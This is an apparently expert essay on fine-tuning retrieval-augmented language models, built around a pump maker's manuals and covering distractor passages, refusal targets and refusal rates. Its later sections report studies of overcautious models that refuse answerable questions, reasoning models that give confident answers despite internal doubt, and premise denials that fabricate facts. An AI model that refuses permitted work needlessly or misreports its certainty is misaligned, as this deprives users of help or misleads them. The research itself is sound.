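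Labeling unsourced advice also doesn't change what the model is trained to do. If the target reads "Not in the manual: check again after 50 hours", the model still has to produce "50" without a source. Thousands of such targets could teach it to invent workshop tips and label them the same way. Excluding the advice from the loss doesn't help either, because the model would still learn to write the label and would then have to put something after it. A safer target gives the torque and adds "These pages do not give an interval for checking the bolts again; ask the service department." The passages in the prompt are enough to verify that the interval is missing, and the company can confirm that the service department is the right place to ask.

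## Adding passages that do not answer the question

If every prompt in the pump maker's training set contains exactly one page, and that page always answers the question, a model can reach a very low loss without checking which pump the page describes. It only has to find a torque figure and repeat it. This does no harm until the search system returns the manual for a smaller pump, the Varda 120, whose flange bolts take 35 Nm. A technician who asks about the Varda 210 then gets the Varda 120's figure, backed by a quotation from a genuine manual.

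A second page in the training prompt can raise the loss of a model that copies any torque it finds, but only if that page gives a torque for a different pump. Suppose another model first checks whether the page names the pump in the question, and each model divides its probability evenly among the figures it considers. If only the first page gives a torque, both models have one candidate and the loss on the figure is zero. If the second page adds a torque for a different pump, the copying model has two candidates and its loss rises to $-\ln \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.69$, while the checking model's loss stays at zero.

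| Page added beside the gold page | Example | Loss when copying any torque | Loss when checking the pump first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | The canteen's opening hours | 0 | 0 |
| Topically related | Varda 210, storage advice | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly correct | Varda 120, assembly, 35 Nm | 0.69 | 0 |
| Deliberately false | An invented page giving 55 Nm for the Varda 210 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first two pages contain no rival figure, so the shortcut still works as well as careful reading. Adding the Varda 120 page penalises only the shortcut. Adding the false page penalises both models equally, because it and the correct page both name the Varda 210, and careful reading can't show which is right. Real models don't behave this neatly, and even a page with no rival figure can lead them to make mistakes.

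### An early result from 1,000 questions

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, measured the damage from irrelevant passages on five benchmarks. Questions in Natural Questions need one search each. Those in 2WikiMQA and Bamboogle need several steps and state them, such as where someone's father died. In StrategyQA and Fermi, the model has to work out the steps itself, for example to decide whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a rhinoceros. Llama 2 13B answered each question with a few solved examples in its prompt and either no passage, the top Google result, or a random passage (the top result for a different question).

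Another method filters passages without training the main model. The main model answers the question first with the passage and then without it. A small second model judges whether the first answer follows from the passage. If it doesn't, the system uses the answer the main model gave without the passage.

| Benchmark | No passage | Top result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random passage, filtered |
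|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMQA | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle | 47.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |
| StrategyQA | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| Fermi | 27.7 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 13.8 | 27.7 |

Random passages lowered every score, and on the last two benchmarks even the top result lowered the score. The filter removed nearly all of this damage, but it also removed two thirds of the gain on 2WikiMQA. There, the entailment model gave 83% of the answers based on top results a probability below one third, although the passages had raised the score on those questions by 12 points. Yoran and colleagues examined such cases by hand and found that the entailment model was wrong in about half of them. In others, the language model had combined the passage with information from its training, so the passage alone didn't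 entail the answer.

A worse problem for the pump maker is that the model answers from memory when the filter rejects a page, so it would invent a figure instead of misreading one.

Copying from the added passage explains only some of the errors. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of the errors caused by low-ranked search results, but in only 37% of those caused by random passages. Some of the losses on multi-step questions came from the model failing to reach any answer within five steps, which happened on 37% of the 2WikiMQA questions with random passages.

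The solved examples in the prompt had an effect that resembles the shortcut. A few helpful passages in them were apparently enough to make the model rely on whatever passage followed. With a random test passage, the score on Natural Questions was 17.2 when the examples included helpful passages and 28.2 when they included no passages.

#### Training on the mix

Yoran and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, and on about 500 and 400 from 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA. At each step the training prompt contained the top result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, with equal probability. They compared this with training on top results only and with training without passages. The averages over the three benchmarks are:

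| Training passages | Tested with top result | Low-ranked result | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Top result only | 60.7 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| Mix | 60.9 | 50.5 | 48.4 |

Training on the mix makes a difference only in the last column, where the model scores about three points higher than with training on top results alone. This brings it back to roughly the 48.7 average of the copy trained and tested without passages. The worst case was 2WikiMQA, where the model trained only on top results scored three points below the copy trained without passages. Top results aren't always helpful, so training on gold passages alone might produce a larger gap.

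One part of the recipe transfers badly to expert data. In most of the low-ranked and random examples, the model had to produce the answer from memory. To avoid training it to invent answers, Yoran and colleagues dropped single-step questions that GPT-3 could not answer unaided. GPT-3 would fail every question about an unpublished torque, so this check has the same drawback as Recall Rewrite. The pump maker can keep these questions by placing the distractors beside the gold page instead of replacing it.

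### Measuring how distracting a passage is

The Varda 120 page is an obvious trap to anyone who knows the product range. For a large archive, a team needs some way to find such pages automatically. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give the model a question and one irrelevant passage, with an instruction to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The score of passage $p$ for question $q$ is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

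$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

If the model gives "NO-RESPONSE" a probability of 0.1 on seeing the Varda 120 page, the page scores 0.9. The calculation takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate an answer. However, a page also scores high if the model ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory, so Amiraz and colleagues use the score only to rank passages for the same question. This weakness should hardly matter with unpublished facts, because the model has no memory of them.

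Passages with higher scores reduce accuracy more. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 80.6% correctly with the gold passage alone, 80.1% with an added passage scoring below 0.2, and 73.9% with one scoring above 0.8. Llama 3.3 70B lost nearly as much accuracy, falling from 81.1% to 75.2% when a hard distractor was added. Scores from different models also correlated strongly, so a small model can probably find distractors for a larger one.

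Amiraz and colleagues looked for hard distractors in three ways:

- An ordinary search returns its highest-ranked passage that does not contain the answer, with or without a reranker, a second model that reorders the results.
- An answer-skewed search subtracts the answer's vector from the question's vector before searching, to find passages close to the question but far from the answer.
- A language model writes passages of four types. For the Varda 210, they might discuss a related part, describe a prototype whose bolts took 30 Nm, call 38 Nm a common misconception, or suggest that the torque may be 45 Nm.

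Ordinary search with a reranker supplied the most distracting passage more often than any other method, but for about 48% of the questions another method supplied it. Among the written passages, the hedged suggestions were the most distracting on average and the related topics were the least. Adding the reranker made the wrong results near the top more distracting, presumably because a passage that two ranking models wrongly score as relevant is also likely to mislead a third model.

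#### Three training sets from the same 800 questions

Amiraz and colleagues built three sets from 800 Natural Questions queries, with five shuffled passages per prompt. "Retrieve" used the top five search results, and "Rerank" used the top five after reranking. In "Hard", half of the prompts contained one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones, while the other half contained the five most distracting passages and no relevant one. The last two columns of the table are averages over the four test sets.

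| Model and training set | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA | WebQA | Relevant passage present | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, none | 37.9 | 35.9 | 67.8 | 41.9 | 60.2 | 20.8 |
| Retrieve | 40.7 | 40.1 | 67.6 | 42.1 | 63.6 | 19.9 |
| Rerank | 39.7 | 39.1 | 64.7 | 41.3 | 61.9 | 18.7 |
| Hard | 42.8 | 43.2 | 74.5 | 49.7 | 65.1 | 31.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 40.3 | 39.3 | 73.5 | 40.6 | 64.6 | 20.1 |
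| Retrieve | 46.9 | 49.5 | 78.7 | 48.0 | 70.7 | 30.7 |
| Rerank | 47.0 | 51.2 | 79.4 | 48.6 | 71.4 | 31.7 |
| Hard | 49.4 | 50.4 | 82.0 | 51.0 | 69.4 | 39.8 |

The Hard set gave the best overall accuracy in seven of eight cases, but most of the gain comes from prompts with no relevant passage, where the model can only answer correctly from memory. When the prompt contained a relevant passage, the Hard set scored 1.5 points higher than Retrieve for the smaller model and 1.3 points lower for the larger one. These results are the most relevant to fine-tuning on unpublished manuals, and they show no clear advantage for hard distractors in a model of 8 billion parameters.

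The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty. The share of prompts without a relevant passage was fixed at one half in the Hard set but depended on the search results in the other two. Part of the large gain in the last column may come from more training on answering without a relevant passage.

### Judging truth or spotting a forgery

Careful reading alone cannot show which passage to trust when one is deliberately false, yet *Finetune-RAG* (Lee, Lin and Tan, 2025) reports nearly perfect results in this case. Each of its 1,653 examples pairs a chunk of a real document with a fictitious counterpart written by GPT-4o, and the target answer uses only the real chunk. After 20 training steps, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the held-out tenth of the data rose from 77.0% to 98.2%, or from about 127 to 162 correct answers out of 165.

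GPT-4o judged an answer accurate if every detail in it appeared in the real chunk, so a vague or partial answer could pass. Such answers probably don't explain the gain, because the separate scores for helpfulness and depth also rose.

It is much less clear what the model learned. Every training and test prompt contained exactly one real chunk and one written by GPT-4o. A model could do very well by recognising GPT-4o's style, or an invented file name, and using the other chunk. Lee, Lin and Tan acknowledge that the fictitious text may have "distributional artifacts" that differ from real search errors. They hope to teach the model to notice clues such as a similarly named company or an outdated document, which is what is needed in the Varda 120 case. Their test can't show whether the model learned to do this or just to spot the fabricated chunk.

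Two changes would improve the test. GPT-4o could rewrite the real chunk too, so that both chunks have the same style, or the competing chunk could be a genuine document about the wrong subject. If accuracy stayed near 98% in both versions, the model would be using the content. A harder test would change one number in an otherwise genuine page, such as 42 to 55. No model should beat chance at choosing between the two copies without a date, a revision number or some relevant memory, and one that did would be exploiting a flaw in the test.

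If the pump maker uses a language model to draft its service notes, a model trained to avoid machine-written text may ignore the newest and best information in the prompt. A training set with machine-written distractors should therefore include machine-written gold passages too. For conflicting copies of the same page, it makes more sense to put revision dates in the prompt and train the model to use them.

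### Topic against length

Distractors also make the prompt longer, and length alone could confuse a model. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of length from the effect of related content, using 270 questions about long documents. They added either two or four documents on the same topic as the source, or the same number chosen without regard to topic. Each added document was 10 to 40 pages long. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

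| Model | Source alone | Two topical | Two random | Four topical | Four random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Topical documents lowered GPT-5 mini's score by three to four points more than random ones did, a statistically significant difference when both sizes are pooled (p = 0.016). The other two models show no consistent pattern. Luo and colleagues ran each test once. Their topical prompts were also somewhat longer in characters despite the matching, so length could explain part of the GPT-5 mini result. Random documents did little harm to any of the three models, whereas random passages greatly lowered Llama 2's score in 2023.

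Passages written to mislead can lower scores far more than real documents on the same topic. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write distractors for each question. On MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 without distractors, 85.0 with random documents and 37.4 with the written distractors. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 85.0, 74.0 and 64.3 in the same three conditions. A passage built around the question is probably much more likely to offer a rival answer, as the Varda 120 page did and the storage advice did not.

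Training on noisy examples does not always help. In experiments by Lee, Jo and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on such data lowered Qwen3 4B's average score with hard distractors from 24.6 to 16.7 over 11 tests, which also cover reasoning and tool use. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the score to 31.5, and an additional reward for identifying the helpful information raised it to 33.4. The researchers attribute the drop to forgetting. However, they did not report results for a copy trained on the same answers without distractors, so the answers themselves could be the cause, and a second model improved under the same supervised training with hard distractors. The additional reward, like RAFT's quoted reasoning, trains the model to identify its source before answering.

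### Choosing the distractors

The prompt the model will receive in use is the best guide to how many distractors to include. If the search returns five pages, the training prompts should usually contain five, even though RAFT's sweep gave the best results with one to three distractors. Training with fewer distractors takes less compute, but it doesn't prepare the model for prompts with many passages.

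Much longer prompts may need a different training method. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Distraction in Long-Context Language Models by Focused Learning*, trained Mistral 7B on prompts with one gold document among 50. For each example they made a second version with the other 49 documents masked out. An additional loss then pulled the model's internal representations of the two versions together:

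$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i, h'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i, h'_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $h_i$ and $h'_i$ represent the full and masked versions of example $i$, sim is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ is a learned scaling factor. The loss is low when the full prompt resembles its own masked version more than it resembles those of other examples, which trains the model to represent the prompt as if the distractors were absent. A matching term compares each masked version with the full prompts.

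Averaged over tests with 10 to 50 documents, exact matches rose from 44.6% to 48.1%. With 50 documents, ordinary training gave 40.0%, the masked versions without the additional loss gave 39.0%, and the full method gave 43.4%. However, both the ordinary and the new method computed the loss on the documents as well as the answer, which Lee, Yoon and colleagues found harmful in their grounded training. The gain might have been smaller over a baseline that computed the loss only on the answer. The method is probably not worth using for five short pages from a pump manual.

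Nearly correct pages give the most useful training signal, and a product range with similar manuals already contains them. Each Varda 210 question could include the matching page for the Varda 120 or 310. These pages are also the most likely to be mislabelled, since another model's manual may contain a note that also applies to the Varda 210. Amiraz and colleagues exclude any passage that contains the answer as text or entails it. This rule is too strict for numbers. If the answer is 42, it would discard a Varda 120 page that gives 42 as a part number. Random pages are safer to label and prepare the model for irrelevant search results, so a few are worth including.

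Shuffling the passages in training keeps the model from learning to favour one position, but it doesn't remove the preferences the model already has. Wu, Liu and colleagues placed the gold document at random positions in training, and their model still did better when it was in some positions than in others, partly because of how Mistral's attention works. When using the trained model, they therefore sorted the documents so that the most relevant one came last, just before the question, which raised the average from 48.1% to 52.0%. Another model may favour a different position, so finding the best order requires testing.

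Like Deußer and colleagues, the pump maker should take its distractors mainly from its own search system, with the reranker switched on if the assistant uses one. Ding and colleagues found that ordinary search results may be enough. Llama 3 8B reached 49.2% exact matches when trained with the top search result, 48.3% with a random pick from the search results, 47.8% with a mix like that of Yoran and colleagues, and 46.0% with the gold passage wherever one was available. For models of 3 billion parameters or fewer, gold passages worked better than random picks, perhaps because a small model needs the answer in the passage to learn the task at all. The pump maker can avoid choosing between gold passages and search results by keeping the gold page beside the distractors.

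If the archive is too small for a search to find convincing wrong pages, a language model can write some. After a major upgrade to the search system, the team should collect new wrong pages, because the ones a better search returns are more convincing.

### When an irrelevant page displaces a known answer

A model can also give retrieved passages too much weight by refusing to answer when they don't help. For example, someone asks why a pump rattles when air gets into the intake, and the search returns three torque tables. The model replies that the pages don't contain the answer, although it could have explained the rattle without them.

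In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) report that models disregarded an answer they knew in over 60% of cases when scientific questions came with irrelevant passages. The irrelevant passages in their experiment still resembled the question's topic. For example, a question about one person's occupation came with passages about other people's occupations. Models used their memory better with irrelevant passages than with conflicting ones or ones that supplied only part of the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites this experiment but describes the 60% figure as a general effect of unrelated passages. Its example is a passage about medieval poetry before a question about a film, which is a more remote pairing than any in the experiment.

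Irrelevant passages still have a large effect on whether models use what they know. Cheng and colleagues tested each model only on facts it could state on its own, using multiple-choice questions with "unknown" as an option and one to four irrelevant passages in the prompt. They told the models to combine the passages with their own knowledge. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50% of the time, Llama 3.1 70B 55% and Qwen 2 7B 81%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did so only 6% of the time, so later reasoning models may also be less affected. When the researchers told the models to state what they knew before answering, the rate fell below 5% for all six models tested, which shows that the models still had the knowledge.

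Cheng and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning causes this, because its examples require either the passage or the model's memory, and seldom both. If so, training only on grounded demonstrations could make it worse. The pump maker can counter it by adding general engineering questions whose prompts contain irrelevant pages and whose targets are the normal answers. Yoran and Amiraz found gains on prompts without a relevant passage, which suggests that such examples work. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) pursues the same aim with reinforcement learning and reports its largest gains on questions the model can already answer.

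As with closed-book demonstrations, this group must contain only questions that the base model already answers reliably from memory, so it can't include a question about the torque of the Varda 210.

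## Examples in which no passage contains the answer

Suppose a technician asks about the Varda 210, and the search returns only the manual for a related product, the Varda 310. The assistant's reply will depend on which target answers its training set paired with failed searches. Published recipes use different targets. RAFT and RA-DIT keep the correct answer, while Finlayson and colleagues replace it with a refusal when none of the model's attempts matches the correct answer.

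### Four targets for one prompt

Suppose the closest passage in the prompt is the assembly page of the Varda 310, which gives 38 Nm. The model could learn to write any of these:

| Target | Text | Claim without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer anyway | "42 Nm." | The torque |
| Refusal | "These pages do not give the flange bolt torque for the Varda 210." | None |
| Supported part only | "These pages cover the Varda 310, whose flange bolts take 38 Nm. They give no torque for the Varda 210." | None |
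| Memory, labelled as such | "These pages do not give the torque for the Varda 210. From memory, it is 42 Nm." | The torque |

Answering only the supported part works best when a question has several parts, such as a torque and a storage temperature. For the pump question, the technician learns that the search found the wrong manual, but also sees the 38 Nm figure and might use it. Leaving out the figure and keeping the rest would be safer.

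The base model can explain trapped air without a manual, so the answer about the rattling pump can say it is from memory. The base model doesn't know the unpublished torque when training starts, so the words "from memory" would be false in that answer, and training would still teach the model to produce "42" without a source.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes a rule that chooses between an answer and a refusal based on the model's own knowledge combined with its passages. The target is a refusal when neither source contains the answer. Under this rule, the question about the rattling pump gets an explanation and the question about the Varda 210 gets a refusal.

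### Correct answers as closed-book demonstrations

In a RAFT training set of 1,000 examples with $P = 0.8$, 200 prompts contain only distractors but still have the correct answers as targets. If the facts are unpublished, those 200 examples are closed-book demonstrations. Their prompts are longer than ordinary closed-book prompts, but nothing in them makes the correct answer, "42", more likely, and a distractor page about the Varda 310 makes "38" more likely.

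A fifth of the examples can supply most of the training signal. Take the losses on "42" from the earlier illustration, 0.105 with the right page and 6.9 without it. The share of the total loss on the torque figures that comes from the 200 examples is then

$$\frac{200 \times 6.9}{200 \times 6.9 + 800 \times 0.105} \approx 0.94$$

By the same arithmetic, about 71% of the initial gradient on the figures' tokens would come from these examples, where the model can't read the answer in the prompt.

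Kang and colleagues' account of blind guessing suggests that a model trained on these examples can't easily learn to connect each pump with a torque that isn't in the supplied pages, but it can learn to give a confident figure in the usual range when no page matches the question. That habit is especially harmful when a search fails. Yoran and colleagues had a similar worry when they dropped questions that GPT-3 could not answer unaided.

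Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a similar case in *Sufficient Context*. They call passages sufficient if they support a plausible, definitive answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a manual page with a misprint is still sufficient, while a page about the wrong pump is not. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved passages and kept the correct answer as the target whether or not the passages were sufficient. In two other training sets, they replaced 400 of the targets with "I don't know", choosing them at random in one set and only from questions with insufficient passages in the other. All figures are percentages of test questions, and every model received passages.

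| Training targets | MuSiQue: correct | Refused | Wrong | HotpotQA: correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 | 46.6 | 9.2 | 44.2 |
| Correct answers throughout | 31.4 | 0 | 68.6 | 43.4 | 0 | 56.6 |
| 400 refusals at random | 23.0 | 1.2 | 75.8 | 41.6 | 0.8 | 57.6 |
| 400 refusals, insufficient passages | 23.0 | 2.2 | 74.8 | 41.2 | 2.0 | 56.8 |

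Training on correct answers eliminated refusals and raised the share of wrong answers by 9 points on one dataset and 12 on the other. On HotpotQA, the model also got fewer questions right. The missing evidence may not have caused these changes, because none of the training targets was a refusal, and that alone might teach a model never to refuse.

The 400 refusals may have failed because too few of the examples with insufficient passages were relabelled. Passages were sufficient for only about 44% of the HotpotQA data used in training, so about 1,120 of the 2,000 examples had insufficient ones. Relabelling 400 left about 720 that still paired insufficient passages with a correct answer. When the passages were insufficient, the model therefore saw an answer nearly twice as often as a refusal. Joren and colleagues also kept whichever checkpoint got the most questions right, which works against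 refusals. A fair test of refusal training would relabel every example with insufficient passages.

### When memorising the collection helps

Zhang, Patil and colleagues keep the correct answers in these examples because they want the model to memorise them. When they varied $P$, including the gold passage in every prompt was not always best. A model that has learned a fixed collection can still answer when a search fails. Bhushan and colleagues examined this on their two IBM books.

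Bhushan and colleagues suspected that ordinary RAFT, which shows each question either with its evidence or without it, makes a model memorise some parts of a book and only read others. Their variant CA-RAFT adds two more copies of the training set, one with relevant passages for every question and one with distractors for every question. Their full method, PA-RAG, uses several differently worded answers to each question and assigns each answer separately to a prompt with or without a relevant passage. It also adds a phrase naming the source of the question.

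The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over two judge models. "Failed" means the search returned nothing from the chapter containing the answer.

| Mistral 7B | Book 1: failed | Succeeded | Book 2: failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, with passages | 59 | 94 | 59 | 73 |
| Closed-book fine-tuning, no passages | 83 | 84 | 70 | 71 |
| RAFT | 77 | 87 | 74 | 78 |
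| CA-RAFT | 79 | 88 | 76 | 79 |
| PA-RAG | 90 | 97 | 83 | 88 |

PA-RAG's results are a strong response to the objection. The model answers most questions correctly after a failed search, when a refusal would not have helped the reader, and it also does best when the search succeeds. But it is clearly using its memory. On book 1, the closed-book model, which had no passages, answered more of the failed-search questions correctly than RAFT did.

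Another experiment by Bhushan and colleagues shows the memorising more directly. They trained a model on book 1, giving it only distractors for every question from chapters 1 to 3 and relevant passages for every question from chapters 4 and 5. They measured token recall, the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear in the response. When the search failed on chapters 4 and 5, this model scored 68.1 and PA-RAG scored 75.0. The model had stored less of what it could read during training, as the loss comparison predicts. When the search succeeded on chapters 1 to 3, it scored 76.0 and PA-RAG scored 79.9, apparently because the model had learned to ignore the passages for those chapters.

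Memorising takes many training examples, though. PA-RAG used about 19,000 for a 76-page book and 126,000 for a 158-page one. Memorising also helps little when the model has already learned the material. In a small test with 50 questions on Wikipedia articles, PA-RAG did about as well as the untrained model, and RAFT's token recall was 11 points lower than the untrained model's.

For PA-RAG, Bhushan and colleagues used distractor-only prompts for 40% of the examples on one book and 60% on the other. They chose these shares by the loss on validation questions from the same books, a criterion that favours memorising. The study includes no model trained to refuse, and its scoring does not distinguish a refusal from an invented answer. When the search failed, PA-RAG still got about 10% of the questions wrong on one book and 17% on the other, and its training targets did not teach it to warn the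 reader.

Training on correct answers without evidence therefore makes sense when the collection is small and stable, nearly all questions concern it, and a wrong answer does little harm. A help desk for discontinued software might qualify. Training on refusals is better when documents change, new products arrive, or an error can damage something. The pump maker's torques call for refusals. If the Varda 210 page exists and the search keeps missing it, fixing the search also takes less work than teaching the model the manual.

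### How models behave without refusal training

Before adding refusals to the training data, it helps to know how often the base model already refuses. Joren and colleagues had people label 115 question-and-passage pairs for whether the passages were sufficient to answer the question. On the 52 pairs with insufficient passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 50% of the time and gave a wrong answer 40% of the time. GPT-4o refused 62% of the time and was wrong 15% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 54% and was wrong 37%.

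A model that refused whenever the passages were insufficient would also lose correct answers. On three public datasets, these models answered between 33% and 61% of such questions correctly. Some correct answers came from memory, some from combining a passage with remembered facts, and some from guessing yes or no. On the hand-labelled set, which Joren and colleagues describe as challenging and dependent on context, the models got only 10% to 23% right. Accuracy on questions about unpublished torques should be 10% or lower.

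Those models date from 2024. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models, mainly open ones and the cheaper tiers of commercial ones. Their questions come from the wiki of the video game Minecraft, and the search index holds the wiki's pages from March 2025. Those pages contain answers to 700 questions. Another 300 are unanswerable because they concern features documented later, such as copper horse armor. The models may also use their memory, but it shouldn't contain the later features either.

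Averaged over 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, the models gave an "I don't know" response to 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval and 56.4% with five retrieved passages. With passages, the rate ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking. Neither model size nor release date predicted the rate.

Joren and colleagues reported the opposite, that passages make models refuse less. On FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused every question when given no passages and 18.6% when given them. But the passages were sufficient to answer 77% of those questions, so we would expect most of the refusals to disappear. Thakur and colleagues' figure is more useful here because they count refusals only on questions that the passages can't answer.

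Models correctly refused less often when the search was more elaborate. When they could request up to two more rounds of search, their average rate of correct refusals fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than one percentage point. Adding a reranker and automatic query rewriting lowered the rate of correct refusals for all 12 models tested. This fits Amiraz and colleagues' finding that a reranker brings up more distracting passages.

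#### The effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, on 20 datasets of questions that a model should sometimes decline. Training to reason at length before answering lowered correct refusals by 24% on average, although it might be expected to help a model notice missing information. The reasoning text often expressed doubt, but the final answer was still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution, but their answers don't state this.

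Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one family of open models, Tülu 3, at successive stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning improved refusals on most kinds of question but made them much worse when the context lacked a key detail, which is the case most like a failed search. They suspect the training data contained too few prompts of this kind. A later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced refusals further.

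In Thakur and colleagues' tests without retrieval, switching on thinking significantly lowered correct refusals for 8 of 13 models and raised them for none. With retrieved passages, the effect was mixed. Thinking raised Qwen3 8B's correct refusal rate from 35.0% to 63.4% but lowered Gemma 4 31B's from 83.3% to 65.0%. A team that fine-tunes a reasoning model should measure its refusals with the same thinking setting that will be used in deployment.

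Many of the lost refusals became denials of the question's premise. When asked how many armor points copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that no such item exists in the game and that it would therefore give 0 points. The equivalent for the pump maker would be "The Varda 210 has no specified torque," which fabricates a fact about the pump while sounding like a refusal. Refusal targets should describe only what the supplied pages lack.

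### Training refusals and citations together

*Trust-Align* is a training set that contains refusals for insufficient passages and cited answers for the rest. To build it, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, proceeded as follows:

1. They took about 10,000 questions from three public datasets and selected up to five supporting documents for each from the top 100 search results.
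2. They varied the mixture of relevant and irrelevant documents to make about 70,000 prompts. For the unanswerable ones, they chose documents similar to the supporting ones but without the answer.
3. GPT-4 assembled the preferred answers from the reference claims, with a citation for each. If the documents didn't support any claim, the preferred answer was a refusal.
4. A Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on the source datasets answered all the prompts, and about 40,000 of its responses contained errors. The worst half became the rejected answers, leaving 19,000 preference pairs for DPO.

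A question counts as answerable if the documents support at least one of its reference claims. If they support only some of the claims, the model should therefore give a partial answer instead of refusing.

On ASQA, the documents supported an answer to 610 of the 948 test questions. Song and colleagues report how many questions each model answered and a combined score for answering and refusing correctly. These two figures are enough to calculate how many questions the model answered without support from the documents and how many it refused despite having support. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, along with Song and colleagues' score for citation quality.

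| Training | Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions answered | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no unanswerable examples | 0% | 100% | 81.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with refusals | 20% | 49% | 81.0 |
| DPO, with refusals | 32% | 35% | 88.3 |

In the first row, a model trained only on prompts whose documents contain an answer never refuses, even though all its training answers have evidence. This result settles a question left open by Joren and colleagues' experiment, and it means the pump maker can't avoid the problem by leaving failed searches out of the training set.

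Refusal examples clearly work, including in supervised fine-tuning. The DPO version makes up fewer answers than the supervised one mainly because it refuses more often, whether or not the question is answerable. Its combined score for answering and refusing is slightly lower, 65.5 against 66.1. DPO has a clearer advantage in citations. Some errors may come from the labels, since an automatic entailment model classified the questions as answerable or unanswerable.

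### Why models refuse too much

Refusing a question that the passages answer is called excessive refusal, and it gets worse on unfamiliar material. Trust-Align's training did not use ExpertQA, whose documents supported an answer to about 31% of the questions, but the trained Llama 3 8B answered only 16%. On the Minecraft questions, Thakur and colleagues found that Trust-Align raised the correct refusals of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the trained model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The retriever found the target passage for 91.0% of the answerable questions, so failed searches can't explain this.

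At that rate of search failure, 1,000 questions from technicians would lead to about 80 correct refusals and 500 needless ones. People would soon stop using the assistant. Thakur and colleagues tested two other models trained to refuse and found that all three had moved along the existing tradeoff between caution and usefulness without improving it.

#### The share of refusals

Many prompts leave some doubt about whether the passages are sufficient. A pump's name may be abbreviated, or a table may have lost its heading. On such prompts, a well-fitted model leans towards whichever outcome was more common in training. If $s$ is the share of refusals in training and $e$ is what the model can make out from the prompt, its odds of refusing are

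$$\frac{P(\text{refuse} \mid e)}{P(\text{answer} \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid \text{insufficient})}{P(e \mid \text{sufficient})} \cdot \frac{s}{1-s}$$

When half the training examples are refusals, the prior odds of a failed search are 1, so even slight evidence of failure makes the model refuse. If searches fail only 9% of the time in use, the prior odds should be about 0.1, and the model should need evidence ten times stronger to refuse.

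That holds when both errors are equally bad. If an invented torque costs $c$ times as much as a needless refusal and the search fails at rate $f$, the share that puts the tipping point in the right place is

$$s = \frac{c f}{c f + 1 - f}$$

| Search failure rate | $c = 1$ | $c = 3$ | $c = 5$ | $c = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 21% | 34% |
| 9% | 9% | 23% | 33% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 56% | 71% |

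The formula assumes that the model's probabilities follow its training mixture and that the failures in training resemble those in use. No experiment described here has tested it, so the share it gives is a first value to try, alongside models trained with a lower and a higher share for comparison.

The share of such examples varies as widely in published work as it does in the table. *FinRAG-12B* (2026), a model for answering banking questions, used 17,795 refusal examples, or 22% of its training mixture, each with passages that were on topic but insufficient. *GRACE* (2026) uses equal numbers of sufficient and insufficient examples. It trains with reinforcement learning, and with a lopsided mixture the model could get most of the reward by always answering or always refusing. This reason for balancing applies less to supervised fine-tuning, where every example has a fixed target.

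#### Measuring the failure rate

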